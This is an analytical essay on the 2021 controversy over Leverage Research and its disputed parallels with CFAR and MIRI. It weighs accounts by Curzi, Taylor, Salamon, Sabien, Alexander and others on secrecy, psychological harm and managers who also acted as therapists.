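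She attributed this to what she called "narrative addiction". People with this problem tell themselves a story in which they are making the world much better, and when something uncomfortable happens, they retreat into the story and do whatever reinforces it. She thought the addiction lay in blocking out whatever would weaken the story, not in having one, since even making tea depends on imagining the tea. She compared the addiction to technical debt, the extra work programmers create for themselves later when they choose a quick fix. She said she had spent much of the previous five years in this state and that it had damaged her ability to listen.

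She thought leaders were especially prone to it. Some people had suggested to her that pairs like her and Anders, or Anders and Yudkowsky, would struggle to have a real conversation, while randomly chosen members of their organisations would get on fine. Anders had noticed this too. In the fights he remembered, the leaders were more opposed to each other, while their staff wanted to get along.

Salamon suggested that it started because effective altruism had relied on promises, and people expected far more glory than they achieved. When the results were disappointing, they protected their hopes by listening less. Habryka disagreed with the premise. He remembered the early movement as focused on immediate action, mostly against global poverty, with high standards of evidence.

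Salamon described a "narrative pyramid scheme" as a movement that produces little of value and keeps going only because each person who accepts its story recruits others. If two groups both keep their people with partly false stories, honest conversation between them is dangerous to both, so they stop talking.

Anders found the idea interesting but defended narratives as a source of morale. He said that people whose morale is too low also reason badly, because they stop looking for ways to improve things. He roughly agreed that people shouldn't block out the truth. Salamon told him she didn't believe he agreed, because he had been upset when critics made it harder for his staff to keep up their morale. She had reacted the same way when people weakened CFAR's story among its own staff, and now considered that a mistake.

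Narrative addiction is hard to test, since almost any refusal to listen could count as an example. It helps explain why the leaders did worse than their staff. But if every organisation in the circle had the problem, it can't explain why Leverage, in Salamon's words, became the official "figure out whether we're supposed to ostracize this month" target. The recruiting and the secrecy explain that better, because they set Leverage apart from the others.

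### The 2018 workshop and the question of membership

Anders described a late attempt to repair the relationship in 2018, when Paradigm Academy held a workshop specifically for people from CFAR and he asked them whether there was room for an alliance. Nothing came of it. Salamon, a CFAR co-founder, didn't remember the workshop and asked whether he had invited her. He hadn't, saying he didn't always keep track of when she was in charge. She replied that she had worked at CFAR continuously and in a leadership role. The workshop supports Anders's claim that he kept trying to cooperate, but he had again approached CFAR's staff without going through Salamon, which was what she was complaining about.

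By 2021 Anders wanted to get out of the rationality community, though he said he had never considered himself a member and didn't read LessWrong. People sent him contradictory messages, some wanting him gone and others not letting him go, and he asked Salamon, Habryka and others for "some sort of reasonable exit strategy".

Salamon answered that Anders was very obviously part of the broader community, partly because he criticised it and recruited from it. Anders asked which years she meant, saying that Leverage had not been doing this recently. Habryka said that people would want to hold Anders accountable for as long as he had power over them, and that he'd had a lot of it for many years. Hesketh-Rowe asked whether this meant nobody who had ever been involved could leave.

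Nobody could formally release Anders anyway. Salamon said that Leverage had tried to be an organisation led by a responsible person, whereas the rationality community never had. Anders thought this was a flaw, believing that communities need leaders and boundaries to protect members from predators.

Later writers have mostly placed Leverage near the edge of the rationalist community. Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, written by a rationalist, includes it among "rationalist-adjacent" groups. Even a regular donor to CFAR and MIRI, who checked LessWrong about once a week, wrote that they had not heard of Leverage before the 2021 controversy. Laurenson reports that many former Leverage members now distance themselves from the community too.

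There is no membership list to settle the question. Salamon has the stronger case for 2011 to 2014, when Anders taught at rationalist workshops and Leverage hired from the community. Anders's case is stronger for the small institute that Leverage became after 2019, though in 2021 it was still applying for a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the funders it lists in its account of competing with rationalists for money.

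## What did the 2021 accounts change?

Until autumn 2021, people who had never spent time around Leverage knew little about it beyond rumours and a few forum threads. An anonymous list of facts about the group appeared on LessWrong in September, and Curzi published her essay on 13 October. Anders apologised to her. Within days of the essay, a post by Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, extended the debate from Leverage to CFAR. She argued that much of what shocked people about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR.

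### What people reported about Leverage

*Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* lists what its author thought anyone who socialised near the group would know. The author had befriended a few members between 2016 and 2018. By this account, perhaps half the members lived in a building that Leverage ran. They signed agreements that barred them from publishing almost anything, and one person got a stern reprimand for starting a personal blog on unrelated topics. They understood that they were guinea pigs for experiments in introspection and group dynamics. The group's purpose was to work out how people and civilisation function while building power, and then to take over the government of the United States or the world. Members believed no other organisation had a plan that could work.

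The author preferred the term "high-demand group" to "cult", and granted that a group can have good reasons to be organised this way. The author had not been harmed, but knew former members who felt severely harmed and others who considered Leverage a deeply worthwhile experiment. Anders was seeking money in a new field, and the author posted so that people dealing with him would know the history.

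Curzi's essay was more than eight thousand words long. In passages that Laurenson quotes, she described many months of "near constant terror at being mentally invaded" by colleagues. She prayed for hours most nights to get rid of "demons" she felt she had picked up from other members, and acknowledged that this sounded insane. She recognised many of her later symptoms in a list of after-effects reported by people who had left cults.

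Her other main claims were about how Leverage was run. A supervisor told her privately that Anders was probably "the best philosopher who's ever lived, better than Kant". The plan for saving the world depended on young recruits turning themselves into people like Elon Musk. Trainers did deep psychological work with people they also lived with or whose funding they decided. People who left signed an unofficial agreement not to speak badly of the organisation. Curzi wrote that it took her years to trust her own judgement again. She didn't think the techniques themselves were bad, but she thought people could get most of them elsewhere.

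Anders first posted a note saying that he didn't plan to defend himself, and that the essay was basically honest and had taken incredible courage to write. He then apologised to Curzi, writing that something really bad had clearly happened to her and that it was in some way his fault. He blamed arrogance, especially his own, for leading Leverage to dismiss useful advice from ordinary sources, and said that shutting out society had left room for "extreme and harmful narratives". His apology strongly supports the outline of Curzi's account, because he had good reason to dispute it. But it doesn't confirm the details, because he did not address her claims individually.

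### Former colleagues who disagreed

Several of Curzi's former colleagues told Laurenson that they supported Curzi and were grateful she had spoken, but thought she had described other people inaccurately. They admitted using the word "séance", for example, but said her essay misrepresented the activity. One member of Curzi's working group said many of her specifics were "diametrically opposed" to what that person believed had happened.

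Another member of the same group, Tee Barnett, gave an account much closer to hers. His colleagues believed that harmful mental "objects" could pass from person to person. They told him he was spreading them without knowing it and asked him to stop seeing a good friend. He refused and left the group. He also said that the short group meditations they used for protection had been surprisingly helpful.

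Others valued their time at Leverage. Nevin Freeman, one of the first employees, said that charting had made him much less anxious around strangers, and he still thinks the psychology researchers were investigating something real. Oliver Carefull, who missed the worst period, went back to work for Anders. An unnamed employee called Leverage the most diverse place they had ever encountered, which is hard to reconcile with the impression of a group united in admiration for its leader.

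Emily Crotteau, who joined in 2015, called early Leverage "very, very idyllic" but says she still has not fully recovered from what came later. Counting satisfied and unsatisfied members would therefore be of little use, because even one member's answer could depend on the year and the subgroup.

Leverage had also given its recruits some warning. By 2016 recruiters were reading candidates a list of apparent side effects that included severe depression, paranoia and physical shaking. This counts against the idea that Leverage hid every risk, but it also means that the leaders knew their methods could have these effects and kept using them.

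### Taylor's comparison

Taylor wrote *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) in response to Curzi and to Aella, a writer and friend of Curzi's. Aella had written that established rationalist communities had "excellent norms that prevent stuff like what happened at Leverage", and that things usually went wrong when a strong leader, an isolated subgroup and new norms were combined. Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, thought this was definitely false. She wrote that most of what people considered bad about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR from about 2017 to 2019.

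Her case rested on these parallels:

- World-saving plans: Nate Soares, who led MIRI, often said that someone needed a plan for making the whole future go well. In one example, a small group would take over the world with the help of advanced AI. Taylor later added Soares's clarification that the group need not be MIRI and that this was an illustration, not a fixed plan.
- Rarity: several people told her that the world would have had no real chance without Yudkowsky. MIRI's researchers were supposed to outpace everyone else partly because they were "actually trying".
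- Secrecy: MIRI told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on. People discouraged Taylor from writing a blog post about when advanced AI might arrive, on the grounds that discussing it could make AI come sooner.
- Self-improvement under people with power: Taylor asked a CFAR instructor whether the idea was to improve yourself until you became Elon Musk, and he said yes. Salamon later told her that this was some people's plan, but that CFAR usually accepted people who didn't change themselves.
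- Isolation: much of her social life took place inside the community, and she grew distant from old friends and family who didn't understand why the work mattered.
- Psychological harm: Taylor had experienced most of the after-effects on Curzi's list. She had a psychotic break in October 2017, which involved psychedelic use, and knew of at least three other people in the surrounding circle who had gone into psychiatric hospitals.

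Taylor also noted some differences. MIRI did not fill her calendar to an absurd degree, and nobody pressed her to sign an agreement when she left. She did not want to argue about which group was worse, and she did not regret choosing MIRI over Google or academia.

The parallels vary a lot in strength. The belief that one's work is rare and important is a weak parallel, because it is normal in ambitious groups, and Taylor said she believed this about her own work. The secrecy is a stronger parallel, even though MIRI's reasons were different from Leverage's, because a researcher who is afraid to write about AI forecasting will also find it hard to criticise the policy that made them afraid.

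To refute Aella's claim about norms, Taylor only needed to show that similar things had happened in the established community, not that they were equally bad. Many replies argued that Leverage was worse. That argument doesn't save Aella's claim, but it does count against Taylor's broader claim that *most* of what was bad at Leverage also happened around MIRI and CFAR.

### The objections

Duncan Sabien, who had worked at CFAR and MIRI for about three years each, objected to treating them as one place. They had shared offices and a lunch table, CFAR ran programmes on MIRI's behalf, and most MIRI staff had been to a CFAR workshop. But he said their rules, expectations and daily life were very different. The distinction matters because Taylor never worked for CFAR, and much of her first-hand evidence, including her account of the research secrecy, concerns MIRI.

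She had anticipated part of the objection. Several people in her examples had worked for neither MIRI nor CFAR, and she acknowledged that this made their troubles hard to attribute to either organisation. Leverage had clear boundaries, whereas CFAR was surrounded by events and conversations that included many people who didn't work there. She added that spreading responsibility this way doesn't help in an actual crisis. Her point is a reasonable criticism of the community, but it gives little reason to think CFAR caused the crises.

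Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and prominent rationalist blogger, thought she had left out the most important fact. By his account, she belonged to a circle around Michael Vassar, a former head of MIRI, who encouraged people to distrust MIRI and CFAR and to take psychedelics. Alexander believed that most of the breakdowns she described involved people from this circle or from a group that had split off from it, though he said he did not have hard evidence for all of his claims. Another person who had been close to Vassar, and who thought their own breakdown was among those under discussion, replied that Vassar played no part in causing it.

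Taylor's post had mentioned Vassar as a collaborator whose criticism worried Salamon. Taylor replied to Alexander that people now believed Vassar had about as much power over other people's minds as Leverage's members had attributed to one another. She said some commenters wanted to isolate him from his friends because of it, while congratulating themselves on not being like Leverage. Alexander agreed this was awkward, but said that anyone who uses the word "cult" already accepts that people can't always reason their way out of a bad group.

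Taylor identifies a real inconsistency but doesn't establish what caused the breakdowns. If Alexander was right about Vassar, the breakdowns are poor evidence against MIRI and CFAR, but his claim doesn't address the secrecy or the debugging.

Alexander also rejected Taylor's suggestion that Leverage had handled strange experiences better by discussing them openly. Taylor said people around MIRI and CFAR discussed subtle psychological influence only covertly, and told others they were crazy for believing it might be possible. Alexander thought MIRI had been right to be concerned about her and, on his reading of her post, to steer her towards ordinary medical treatment. Later evidence favours his view, since members of Leverage did take such ideas seriously together, and by late 2018 many were acutely paranoid about one another.

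Other critics argued that the harm at Leverage was of a different kind. Someone who had worked for both CFAR and MIRI, and was close to about half of CFAR's staff from mid-2017 to mid-2020, was very confident that the harm was also more widespread. Aella pointed out that, in Curzi's account, Leverage had treated a colleague's psychotic break as an achievement. No one described anything like that at CFAR, and no one reported that CFAR had asked an employee to avoid a friend for fear of mental contagion, as Barnett's group had.

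The most direct comparison comes from the LessWrong discussion *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research*. Someone who had spent a couple of months at Leverage in 2014 rated organisations by how much they could distort people's sense of reality. Leverage got about 9, apparently out of 10. None of the others, which included MIRI, CFAR, CEA and several start-ups, would have scored above about 7. These ratings are one person's impressions. They fit the criticism that Leverage was worse, but they don't imply that the others were fine.

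Aella and others were also upset about the timing. Taylor's post soon had more than three times as many comments as Curzi's, and Salamon learned that a couple of people had put off writing about Leverage because of it. Far more people had dealt with CFAR, which partly explains the difference, but Leverage was also harder to talk about. One commenter had broken a privacy agreement to ask an outsider for a second opinion about Leverage, and had lost a friend over it.

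### Debugging and the trainer role

The comparison of staff practice is more useful than the argument about breakdowns, because several people who worked at CFAR described the same thing. Debugging means using psychological techniques to help someone with a personal or practical problem. It is a bit like informal therapy, so it matters whether the helper also has power over the person's job.

Leverage combined the two roles on purpose. *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* describes a trainer as roughly a manager and a therapist in one. Employees were expected to have sessions with a trainer who also evaluated their work, and to train others in turn. Curzi added that people debugged their subordinates or equals, never their superiors. Laurenson reports that many members lived in buildings the leadership controlled, and that some foreign members' visas depended on their jobs. Refusing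 a session could therefore seem very risky.

An anonymous former CFAR employee described something similar there, writing that junior staff could hardly avoid being debugged by Salamon and other leaders, while leaders could easily avoid it themselves. Staff also had to take part in circling, a group practice in which people talk openly about what they feel and notice about one another. Together, the two practices made it hard for junior employees to keep their thoughts and feelings private.

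Sabien, who was at CFAR from October 2015 to October 2018, found the complaint about debugging more extreme than his own experience but not absurd. He remembered fewer than five sessions with less senior colleagues, none of which he had pushed for. He agreed more strongly about circling. After new employees joined a group that had built up trust, he boycotted the sessions for several months, until he was told that attending was part of his job.

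Eli Tyre, who worked at CFAR from 2016 to 2020, said the account did not resemble his experience at all. He said he could easily turn down debugging, had sought out most of it himself, and had sometimes debugged Salamon. He had deep conversations with her about once every four months. He also objected to the term "rank-and-file" staff, since CFAR never had more than 10 or 11 people and they took turns leading projects. But he knew of cases that seemed more fraught than his own, and thought he had been too willing to defer to Salamon early on.

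Salamon's reply is the best evidence because she was admitting a fault of her own. She wrote that she could think of at least three people who had had a lot of debugging "sort of forced on them", in ways that were clearly not okay in hindsight. She thought this was more common in CFAR's early years and that many others had not experienced it. She added that people with power easily underestimate such problems, and offered to help anyone who wanted to survey past and present staff.

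Three is a lot for such a small organisation. Still, a CFAR colleague said Salamon had agreed in an earlier conversation that the problem was about a tenth as bad as the one Curzi described. The difference seems to be that CFAR let some managers slide into acting as therapists, whereas Leverage made this part of the job.

Salamon also regretted using circling at workshops for computer scientists interested in AI risk, where some participants hoped to be hired. She had come to think that it can be quite harmful for people to open up emotionally in front of someone they need to please. This explanation applies equally well to Leverage's trainers, and it doesn't assume that anyone had bad intentions or strange beliefs.

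### "Speaking for the Dead"

CFAR had already begun to examine its own past. In a comment under *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, Salamon described a recent meeting where current and former staff tried to name as much as they could of what had happened at CFAR, especially things that people seemed to have hidden, intentionally or not. They called it "Speaking for the Dead", after a novel by Orson Scott Card. Salamon found it healing and hoped that former members of Leverage could do something similar.

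Sabien, CFAR's former curriculum director, replied that he had been invited but had declined because he could not make himself believe that he was really welcome or that it would be safe to attend. He stressed that this was a fact about him, not the meeting, and added that he was not the only former employee who stayed away. He later seemed to regret declining, because he had seen signs that Salamon was asking for feedback and changing her approach.

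His absence limited what the meeting could uncover, since people who distrust an organisation often have the most to say about its faults. But he said publicly that CFAR had never asked him to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and he went on to criticise it by name.

### Later judgements

Leverage's former head of operations published a long essay in December 2021. She argued that anyone who seriously tries to understand psychology is likely to "discover very strange things along the way". One reader, who had heard for years that Anders was either a genius or an evil cult leader, valued the essay for showing what ordinary days at Leverage were like.

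Anders published the findings of an internal inquiry in 2022. It attributed many of the bad experiences to the difficulty of psychological self-improvement and to the demands of an unusual, emotionally intense project. Crotteau and another former researcher, James Dama, had taken part hoping for some accountability. They told Laurenson that the inquiry had "whitewashed" the old Leverage.

Laurenson's article, free to read on Substack, is the most detailed history so far. In *The Story Behind 'The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0'*, she is unusually open about her position. Dama, one of her main sources, is a close friend, and Anders was among those who encouraged her to write about Leverage. She withdrew the article from *New York Magazine* after two years because she felt that any version it published would be subtly hostile. Fact-checking could not correct for what she chose to emphasize.

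Habryka, the former Leverage intern, criticised that emphasis. He thought the article was almost all literally true but made it seem that Leverage had fallen apart because its members ran into ancient magic, through no fault of their own. He said it left out lies by Leverage staff, spies placed in other organisations and an attempt to take over CEA. He also said several people had clearly had psychotic breaks at Leverage. Laurenson had found little evidence of any, but relied partly on the absence of any professional diagnosis, which is weak evidence in a group that treated its problems internally.

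The article is more useful for its dates, which make CFAR an unlikely source of the practices behind the strangest events. A funder introduced members of Leverage to an energy healer in 2015 and to a teacher of bodywork, a practice involving physical touch, in 2017. In July 2018, Crotteau called a meeting about the dangers of bodywork. She says Anders rebuked her for making people less willing to experiment, while Anders says he thought she and her friends were trying to monopolise bodywork. The panic over contagious mental objects came later that year, when Anders had not taught at CFAR for about four years.

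Former Leverage members told Ozy Brennan, for an essay in Asterisk, that no single wrongdoer was responsible for what happened there. Some of the small research groups stayed basically normal to the end, while others fell into cycles of abuse in which everyone was both victim and perpetrator. This supports the part of Aella's theory about isolated subgroups much better than the part about a strong leader. But it probably understates Anders's responsibility, since he designed the project so that these groups could choose their own direction, and Crotteau says he discouraged her when she tried to slow one of them down.
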